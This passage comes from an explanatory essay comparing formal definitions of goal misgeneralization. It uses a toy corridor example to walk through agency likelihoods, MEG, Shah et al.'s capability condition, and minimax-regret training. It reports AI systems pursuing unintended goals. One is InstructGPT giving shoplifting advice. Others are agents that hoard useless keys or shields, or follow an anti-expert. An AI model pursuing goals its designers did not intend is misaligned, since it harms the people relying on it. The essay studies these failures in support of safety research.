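The corridor also shows a problem with the posterior over goals. After five steps right, the right end and the left end each have a likelihood of 1/6, so the observer concludes that the system is probably an agent but can't tell which end it wants. This happens because ε, the random-action rate, can be as high as 1, so the observer has to give weight to an agent that wants the left end and gets every step wrong. Capping ε at one half fixes this. The right end then has a posterior probability of 63/64, while the likelihood of the agent mixture stays at 1/6 and the probability of agency at 0.84. The problem is worst with two possible moves, because avoiding the best one leaves only the other. With four moves, an agent that always avoided the best one would choose among the other three, and would rarely walk straight to somewhere else.

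Langosco and colleagues mention two other ways to define the agent likelihood. One is to train a reinforcement learning system on each candidate reward and see how often it produces the trajectory. This would account for how real systems learn, but they acknowledge that nobody could compute it in practice. The other, which they call a popular choice, is the maximum entropy model, where the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)) and R(τ) is its total reward. In the corridor, if reaching the desired end is worth 1, the probability of agency for five steps to the right is 0.64 under this model. If it is worth 10, as the coin is in CoinRun, the probability is 0.94. The goal and the five steps are the same in both cases, so the definition also needs a convention about the scale of rewards.

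### The limits of the comparison

Langosco and colleagues list three limitations of their definition. A useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, the computation becomes intractable in large and complex environments, and the division into agents and devices does not suit systems made of several agents.

The difficulty with priors matters because the observer can only find a goal that is on the list. In the gridworld, every candidate goal was a place. In another of the paper's experiments, agents learned to open chests with keys in mazes where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful instead, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, although they needed only half. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. An observer whose list contained only places would have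 had to explain this behaviour as a clumsy attempt to reach a place or as the work of a device.

There is also no natural limit on which devices to include. Orseau and colleagues consider the most general option, allowing every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. One such program is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that interpreter, which limits how strongly the agent description can be favoured. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but the framework does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complex goals to compensate.

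"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" explicitly defines agency relative to an observer. That is reasonable for Dennett's purposes, but it is more awkward in a definition of failure, because two researchers who study the same accident and choose different devices could disagree about whether goal misgeneralization had occurred, and neither would be wrong.

Later mathematical work also casts doubt on whether agents and devices are separate classes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic policy is the unique best policy for some combination of goal and environment, and presents this as a challenge for tests like Orseau and colleagues'. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), points out that those tests assume the classes of agents and non-agents are already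 well defined. The corridor result of 0.50 is a simple instance of the problem.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but do not use devices. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. This gives a degree of goal-directedness, whereas Langosco and colleagues' definition gives a yes or no.

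The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For a utility function U (a score for outcomes, like the reward functions above), MacDermott and colleagues consider every average score that some policy could achieve. For each one they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. In the environments that reinforcement learning normally uses, these policies form a single family controlled by a rationality parameter β. When β is 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the best predictor in the family over random guessing:

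MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the policy under study and π′ ranges over the family. D is one of the policy's decisions, Pa_D is the information available when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what the policy actually does.

The example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best predictor in the family assigns that move a probability of 80 percent, and the mouse scores 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

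Right-walker makes five such choices, and for the goal "end at 5" its steps are the only ones that succeed. The best predictor forecasts each step with certainty, while a random guesser gives each a probability of 1/2. The score is therefore 5 × (0 − ln(1/2)) = 5 ln 2, or about 3.47 nats, which is the maximum. The coin gives a different picture:

| Goal | Training (coin at 5) | Test (coin at −5) | Equal mix of both |
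|---|---|---|---|
| End at 5 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| End on the coin | 3.47 | 0.03 | 1.06 |

In training, the two goals predict Right-walker's behavior equally well. In the test, the coin goal is almost useless for predicting it. The 0.03 comes from a prediction based on Right-walker avoiding the coin, which rules out one sequence in 32. Breaker acts at random in the test and scores 0 for every goal. MEG therefore separates Right-walker from Breaker without anyone having to decide what a device can see. But MacDermott and colleagues did not propose MEG as a definition of goal misgeneralization, and anyone who used it as one would have to choose what score counts as goal-directed. MEG also can't distinguish a goal from a reflex, since a table that always outputs "right" would score 3.47 too.

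The measure gives a policy the same score for a goal and for its opposite. Suppose the goal is to end as far left as possible, with every extra cell to the left worth a little more. Right-walker does as badly as possible at this but still scores 3.47, because a predictor with a negative β always predicts the worst action, which is the one Right-walker takes. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure captures how unlikely it is that a policy's result is an accident, and that such consistent failure is not an accident. They also offer a variant that makes the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, which would give Right-walker −3.47 for the leftward goal. The variant would probably suit a study of misgeneralization better, because the basic measure gives the same score to an agent that reliably avoids what its designers want and one that reliably achieves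 it.

MEG avoids the problem of reward scale. Doubling every reward halves the best predictor's β, so the score stays the same.

It also gives narrow goals higher scores. For "end anywhere to the right of the centre", which half of all sequences achieve, Right-walker scores only ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small gridworld where the agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to three, the score of the best policy for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8. When they let a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. When an observer uses the measure to name a misgeneralized goal, the highest-scoring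 goal may therefore be narrower than the one the system has, because the observer has seen the system achieve its goal in only one way.

The equal-mix column in the table illustrates another limitation that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the score depends on which situations are averaged. Almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. With the CoinRun work in mind, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour after a shift, but they leave this to future work. Computing MEG also requires running policies in the environment and may be infeasible in large environments. The result depends on which variables the goals may refer to. If goals may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

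### Objections and successors

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Two of their cases seem less damaging than others. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. In the other, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. If every action leads to the same utility, random choice is the only policy in MacDermott and colleagues' family, and the score is 0. That seems right, since such a situation provides no evidence about what the mouse wants.

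Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description predicts the same path through a simple maze, and one can always add more detail. The CoinRun researchers faced this problem in practice when they had to choose between "move right" and "get to the wall".

Rajcic and Søgaard also explain why having several agents causes trouble. When two mice in the maze compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. If one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for calculating such strategies, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Langosco and colleagues' definition has the same problem, since applying it requires knowing the best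 action for each candidate goal.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the MEG paper, went on to argue that such measures mix up willingness and ability. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time may have a poor nose or may not care much about cheese, and it scores 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with the best it could do given its abilities:

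GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀])

In this formula, R_π is the agent's total reward, R_π₀ is the reward of a random policy, and the maximum is over policies π_c with the same relevant capabilities as the agent. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance.

They tried this on eight language models available in early 2025, in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers also asked each model just to estimate the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately. Most of the models did worse than these simulations predicted, often because they took too few measurements when measuring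 was only part of the task.

In the corridor test, if we assume Right-walker can walk to either end, it scores −1/31 for the coin and 1 for the right end. Breaker scores 0 for both. To tell them apart, the observer still has to think of the rival goal and score both agents on it too. Everitt and colleagues did not need to do this, because they were studying how hard models try at a given task.

More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how a rival goal affects a model's behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still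 reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 percent went towards the key.

This behaviour resembles that of the key-collecting agents in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, but it is milder. The model pursued the intended goal but was also drawn somewhat towards another. Langosco and colleagues' definition would not count this as goal misgeneralization, since the reward stayed high. Their posterior over goals would also describe it poorly if the candidate goals were single squares, because the steps towards the key would count as random errors.

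## Must the system still be able to do the intended task?

Langosco and colleagues' definition has no condition on what a system is still able to do, so Half-blind, which can't see to its left, gets the same classification as Right-walker. Shah and colleagues added such a condition in October 2022. Under their definition, a failure is goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the capabilities it would need for the intended task. If it lacks them, the failure is one of capability, however purposeful the behaviour looks.

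The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization affects how one would repair the system. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. Improving the outcome predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward predictions are biased, the same improvement lets the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

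### The definition step by step

Shah and colleagues begin with any system that learns a function from inputs to outputs. For an image classifier, the function maps images to labels, and for a reinforcement learning agent, it is the policy. Training selects the function's parameters θ using a score s(f_θ, D_train), which measures how well f_θ does on the training data. The score also determines the intended goal.

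The next two steps define capabilities and goals, both relative to a setting such as training or the test:

- A model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean changing the prompt or training the model on a little more data.
- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a setting if the model already does that task well there, with no tuning.

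A goal in this sense is a capability that a model displays without tuning, and a model can have several goals at once. In training, Right-walker's behaviour is consistent with both "end on the coin" and "end at 5".

Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three conditions hold in the test:

1. The model has the capabilities necessary for the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
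3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, "desire" anything, run a search as Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizers do, or come from reinforcement learning. It even covers a flight-booking assistant with only three adjustable numbers. An observer also no longer needs a list of devices or prior weights for goals. But a looser question replaces the exact inequality: whether one can view the behaviour as doing some other task well.

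The idea of capability comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a study of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex by Chen, Tworek and colleagues. They counted a model as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training, or direct changes to the network could get it to do the task. The technique had to draw on capabilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", which is close to circular. Shah and colleagues' comparison with learning from scratch could be measured. They still call their definition provisional, and say that what counts as quick tuning is "a thorny question".

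### Retuning the corridor policies

Suppose someone retrains each corridor policy by showing it correct walks with the coin at −1, −3 or −5, the three cells in the left half where a five-step walk can end. Suppose also that a fresh network needs 5,000 of these demonstrations to learn the task. The costs below are invented, but they show how the verdicts depend on the meaning of "quickly":

| Policy | Demonstrations needed | Share of the cost from scratch | Verdict if "quickly" means under 10% | Verdict if it means under 0.5% |
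|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0 | 0% | No failure | No failure |
| Right-walker | 50 | 1% | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
| Half-blind | No number is enough | – | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| Breaker | 400 | 8% | Breakdown: capable, but no other goal | Capability failure |

Under the looser threshold, the definition separates Right-walker from Half-blind even though they take identical steps in the test. Right-walker can see the coin and would only have to learn a new destination. Half-blind can't tell the three positions apart, so if they are equally likely, it will find the coin at most a third of the time, however long the retraining lasts. Under the stricter threshold, Right-walker counts as a capability failure too.

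Whether Half-blind counts as capable also depends on which situations the retraining covers. In the actual test the coin is always at −5, so Half-blind could learn to walk left whenever it sees no coin. It would then do the task perfectly and count as capable, even though it still couldn't see the coin. To get the intuitive verdict, we have to check the capability over more situations than the test contains. Chen and colleagues also required that a model be capable of distinguishing the situations that call for different outputs before they called it misaligned. That condition would help here, but Shah and colleagues left it out.

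The method of tuning also matters. Suppose Right-walker learns by trial and error instead, and steps left only 1 percent of the time. With the coin at −5, it needs five left steps in a row to get any reward, which happens once in 10 billion episodes. An untrained policy that moves at random succeeds once in 32, so Right-walker would be far harder to train by this method. The definition requires only that someone *can* tune the model quickly, so presumably one fast method is enough. But then a failed attempt at tuning is not conclusive proof that the capability is missing.

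### What the 2022 examples show

Shah and colleagues chose their examples by three criteria. The model should behave well in training and badly in the new setting, without any tuning in between. It should have clear capabilities that it visibly keeps in the new setting. It should also get a near-optimal score on "some non-trivial task", so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

The second criterion is weaker than the definition's first condition because it requires only some clear capabilities, which one can see by watching the agent, rather than the capabilities needed for the intended goal. Shah and colleagues report no tuning run for any of their examples, so the new part of the definition went largely untested.

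The best-known example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that followed an anti-expert to the wrong spheres and scored far below a random policy. The agent came from earlier work on cultural transmission, in which agents learn by copying others, and was not built to show this failure. In training, the expert sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres and continue alone.

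The agent clearly kept its skills at navigation and imitation, but the intended task also required it to abandon a bad guide. Shah and colleagues argue that this is straightforward in principle, since the agent observes its own rewards. Nobody measured how much training the agent would have needed to learn to do this. If it needed nearly as much as a new agent would, its failure would count as a capability failure under the definition.

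The same agent got stuck when the researchers flipped its view. The capability condition may not exclude this case, because a trained network might adapt to an upside-down picture much faster than an untrained one could learn the whole task. If so, the stuck agent was capable of the intended task. The third condition still excludes it, and separates it from the agent that followed the anti-expert, because getting stuck doesn't look like doing some other task well.

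The capability condition is more clearly met in an example with a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it answered 8.

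The prompt had described a computer that gives the value once it knows all the variables, so the question was redundant. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher then answered correctly, which shows that it could do the sum. An eleventh dialogue with no unknowns might well have fixed the problem, though Shah and colleagues don't report trying one. Since the ten dialogues were the training data, adding an eleventh could count as either quick tuning or more training.

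In the example closest to a tuning run, the agent never stopped learning and had no separate test. It earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization. But if the slow recovery shows how much tuning the agent needed, the agent was not capable of chopping sustainably when it failed. The recovery may overstate the tuning needed, because an agent can learn very little in a world with almost no trees.

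The same question arises in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly as much reward in the test when the coin was invisible as when it was visible, so they were evidently hitting it by accident. They may have seen the coin and ignored it, as Right-walker does, or never learned to pick it out of the picture, more like Half-blind. A tuning run could help decide between these explanations.

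### How far the definition stretches

Because the definition applies to any learned function, Shah and colleagues also count image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They interpret the system as having the goal of detecting rulers instead of tumours. Another classifier, which other researchers had deliberately trained on pictures of wolves in snow, called an animal a wolf if there was snow and a husky if there wasn't.

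These cases don't fit the definition equally well. The snow classifier ignored everything but the snow, so it does another task, detecting snow, almost perfectly. The lesion classifier only tended to respond to rulers, which is weaker evidence that it detected them well. Shah and colleagues list the retained capability in both cases as "image feature detection". Recognising a tumour takes much more than that, and a network that could rely on rulers in training may never have learned to do it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues more generally that in realistic settings a wrong goal may often bring capability failure with it. Langosco and colleagues had already warned that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples.

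OpenAI fine-tuned the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Yet when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" did as well in training as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

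But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The raters may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the model learned what it was trained to do and the fault lay in the feedback. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. They couldn't settle it with their definition, which takes the intended goal from the training score. An observer who doesn't know how that score treated harmful questions can't apply the definition, even with full access to the finished model.

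The requirement of "some non-trivial task" leaves still more to judgement. In another example, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields, which were now useless. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it didn't ignore the apples. Shah and colleagues place the agent's goal in the middle of a spectrum and call that goal "collect apples and shields". Whether the agent's score on that task is near-optimal depends on how much a shield is worth relative to an apple, and an observer can choose the ratio to suit the behaviour.

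There is no test for "non-trivial" either. One could require that random behaviour seldom achieves the task. "End at 5" meets that requirement, but so does "stay near the top of the map", which the stuck agent does very well. An observer rules out the second task because it seems a pointless goal, and that judgement isn't based on the score.

### Measuring whether a capability is there

Since 2025, researchers have studied the capability half of the definition for a different reason. They want to know whether fine-tuning a language model reveals a skill it already had or teaches a new one, because a dangerous hidden skill may be easy to unlock. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't determine which of these happens. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can add behaviours the model would never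 have produced, and reinforcement learning may only make existing ones more likely.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the network's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. A skill that returns after a few minutes of fine-tuning is therefore present under Shah and colleagues' definition but absent under this one, which would count Right-walker as capable only if someone could redirect it without retraining it.

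Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how much the model absorbed from the data that helps it predict new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing between two labels, which gives a loss of one bit per example, and predicts perfectly after learning from one example. Its sum is 1 bit. A model that guesses for 100 examples before predicting perfectly has a sum of 100 bits, though both models finish with perfect scores.

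This could do more than replace one threshold with another, because the two kinds of learning also follow different patterns. The bits absorbed per example fall steadily as the dataset grows when fine-tuning brings out an existing skill, but may rise first when it teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching models a related skill beforehand cut the information they needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of language models, finds that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of an existing skill. However, the result depends on the training algorithm, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, while most standard examples of goal misgeneralization are reinforcement learning agents.

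One can also measure how quickly a model can be tuned by the number of parameters that have to change. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A model might be quick to tune by this measure but slow by the number of examples needed, or the reverse, and Shah and colleagues don't say which measure they mean.

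The most direct measurements of their ratio come from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models without ever scoring the models' replies to check, then added those replies to the training. The most advanced versions reached the target level with less than 1 percent of the data that a fresh model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up period that contained none of the missing replies. A threshold of 2 percent would therefore give opposite verdicts depending on whether the warm-up is counted.

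Marosi and Antal also gave the models a scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard to learn from scratch. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it as to learn the true rule, so they had some preparation specific to chess. But if the true rule takes 0.5 percent of the data needed to learn it from scratch, a scrambled rule that takes 16 times as much still needs only 8 percent. Under a 10 percent threshold, the model would count as having a "capability" for an arbitrary rule. Comparing the intended task with a scrambled one of equal difficulty would be a better test than comparing it with learning from scratch.

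Capabilities in this sense also appear as a model improves at other things. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for the capitals of countries from models with 7 billion parameters. At three successive stages of training, one of these models needed 15, 11 and 1.8 percent as much training to learn the capitals as it would have needed from scratch. With a threshold of 10 percent, the model acquires the capability between the last two stages without training on any of the withheld answers. More capable models will therefore meet the first condition for more tasks, and the same mistake can change from a capability failure into goal misgeneralization without any change in behaviour.

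Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that safety evaluators put about as much effort into tuning as a motivated bad actor would, while conceding that there is "no clear boundary". That standard suits a dangerous skill that somebody might want to unlock. It doesn't apply to Right-walker, because nobody is trying to unlock anything there and the only question is how to describe a failure that has already happened.

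## Can the definition be stated as a disagreement between two goals about the best policy?

Shah and colleagues' capability condition depends on how quickly someone could retrain a system. Some other definitions leave out retraining and compare the best policies for the intended goal with the best policies for a proxy goal, which favours the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some new situations.

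Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give the shortest version. Let R be the intended reward and π^R a policy that maximises it. A policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is another reward R′ such that

in training: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in the test: π ≈ π^R′ ≉ π^R

The symbol ≈ means "behaves approximately like". The policy behaves like a maximiser of R′ throughout, but like a maximiser of R only in training. If R′ rewards ending at cell 5, Right-walker meets the definition, and so does Half-blind, because it takes the same steps.

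Armstrong and colleagues don't specify how close "approximately" has to be, and their CoinRun experiment shows why that matters. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, so the agent was probably collecting coins by accident. But in at least one level the agent got stuck on the left, in front of some monsters. A perfect maximiser of "get to the right-hand end" would have found a way past them if there was one.

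A reward can also have several best policies that behave differently. In this experiment, R′ gives 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end and nothing afterwards. Once there, the agent can jump against the wall for the rest of the episode, as the trained agent did, or go back for the coin, and its total reward under R′ is the same either way. A more precise definition would compare all the best policies for one goal with all the best policies for the other.

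### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make that comparison one level at a time. They write V^R(π; θ) for the average total reward that policy π earns under goal R in level θ. The policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for R̃ is also best for R. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for R̃ has regret greater than C under R, where C is a number the designer chooses.

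Suppose the proxy goal in the corridor is "end at 5". With the coin at 5, both goals require five steps to the right, so the level is non-distinguishing. With the coin anywhere else, a policy that is best for the proxy goal earns 0 out of a possible 1, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 1.

Swapping the two goals can change whether a level is distinguishing. Suppose the coin is at 5 and the proxy goal is "end anywhere to the right of the centre". A policy that stops at cell 1 fully achieves the proxy goal but earns no coin, so the level is distinguishing, and training on it penalises some policies that serve the proxy goal. If instead the designer wants the agent to end anywhere to the right of the centre and the proxy goal is "end at 5", every policy that ends at 5 also satisfies the designer, so the same level is non-distinguishing. The definitions are about whether training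 in a level gives the agent any reason not to pursue the proxy goal, and in the swapped case it gives none.

A level counts as distinguishing if even one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. In one of the paper's mazes, a mouse should fetch some cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can achieve the proxy goal, so every policy is equally good for it, including policies that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a mouse that wanted the corner might still happen to eat the cheese. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

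If C is above 0, some levels are neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing, because pursuing the proxy goal there reduces performance on the true goal, but never by more than C.

A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is then an increase in the probability of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1. The corridor's original training and test are the extreme case, with α = 0 and β = 1.

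This definition describes a kind of situation in which goal misgeneralization can happen, but places no condition on the policy. Seeker faces the same shift as Right-walker but gets the coin. The paper describes a misgeneralizing policy only informally, and a formal condition on the policy first appears in the conclusion of a theorem.

### Why ordinary training permits the failure

Since ordinary training never maximises average reward perfectly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it finds some policy within ε of the best average over the training levels. They also scale rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one of the policies that training might find

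- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls short of the best deployment score for the intended goal by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy, which in every level follows some policy that is best for the proxy goal. In the distinguishing levels, it follows one whose regret under the intended goal is above C. Its regret is zero in the non-distinguishing levels, because there the best policies for the proxy goal are also best for the intended one. In training, the distinguishing levels have probability α and its regret in each is at most 1, so its average regret is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, its regret is above C with probability β.

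Suppose that 1 percent of the corridor's training levels have the coin at −5 and the rest have it at 5, while in deployment the coin is always at −5:

| Policy | Average score in training | Score in deployment | Worst regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right-walker | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-blind | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaker | 0.9903 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Right-walker is within 0.01 of the best training score and gets nothing in deployment. If training stops as soon as it finds a policy within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at Right-walker.

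Training may also stop at Breaker, which scores very slightly better. The theorem shows that training could produce a misgeneralizing policy, but not how likely that is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the model.

### Training against the worst case

Right-walker has a good average because the levels where it fails are rare. If an adversary could choose the levels, it would pick only those, and Right-walker's average would drop to 0. Minimax expected regret is a training objective based on this idea. Its solution is the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary picks the distribution of levels, Λ, to maximize that regret.

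min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best score in deployment, for any α and β. The paper's policies can observe which level they are in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level, and the minimum is 0. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. An appendix contains a proof of the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax solution.

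This proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so a designer doesn't have to guess what the agent might pursue instead. But the guarantee covers every kind of failure, including breakdown. In the table, Breaker's worst regret is almost as high as Right-walker's, and an adversary would choose the same levels against both. Regret measures only how badly a policy fails, so it can't define goal misgeneralization on its own.

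The guarantee also requires that the adversary can choose from all the levels that might occur in deployment, and that the reward correctly reflects the intended goal in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often specify rewards badly in the rare cases that the adversary searches for.

The agent must also be able to see which level it is in, or the bound gets weaker. Suppose the only policies available are those that, like Half-blind, can't see the left half of the corridor, and the coin can be at any of the six cells where a walk can end. These policies can't tell coins at −5, −3 and −1 apart, so the best they can do in the worst case is reach each one a third of the time, which leaves a maximum regret of 2/3. If the coin is always at −5 in deployment, one of these policies could score 1 by always walking left, but the minimax guarantee is only that the agent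 will score within 2/3 + ε of that.

The objective may not penalize mistakes that better training would easily fix. Since a regret of 2/3 is unavoidable on the left, a policy that misses two thirds of the coins it can see has the same worst-case regret as one that gets them all. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain that once the agent reaches this bound, the adversary samples only levels where the agent can't improve, so learning stalls on the other levels. They propose a refined objective to deal with this.

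### Mazes with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three kinds of maze, each a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. In two of the mazes the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and in the third it earns 1 for each chest it opens.

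| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents from standard training scored poorly on the distinguishing levels. To check that the agents had not simply broken down, the researchers also measured their scores on non-distinguishing levels and their scores by the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. Both were high, although nobody had rewarded the proxy goal.

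These shares are high enough to be worrying. In Cheese in the Corner, standard training still failed when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. An agent that ignores the cheese in those levels lowers its average training score by at most 0.01, which is hard to notice in a training record.

To approximate minimax regret, the researchers used two methods that store levels on which the agent seems to have high regret. PLR can only replay levels that have already come up. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, although in the main experiments these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score in each level. The researchers tried a realistic estimate (the highest score the agent had achieved in that level) and an ideal one (calculated by searching the maze for the best route).

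In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1 percent of the training levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was robust in all three mazes at every share above 0. With the realistic estimate, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely got a high score in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated the highest achievable score there and trained on those levels too little.

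These methods can't select a level that never or almost never appears, regardless of what the theorem guarantees for a perfect adversary. In another experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then prevented the failure even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

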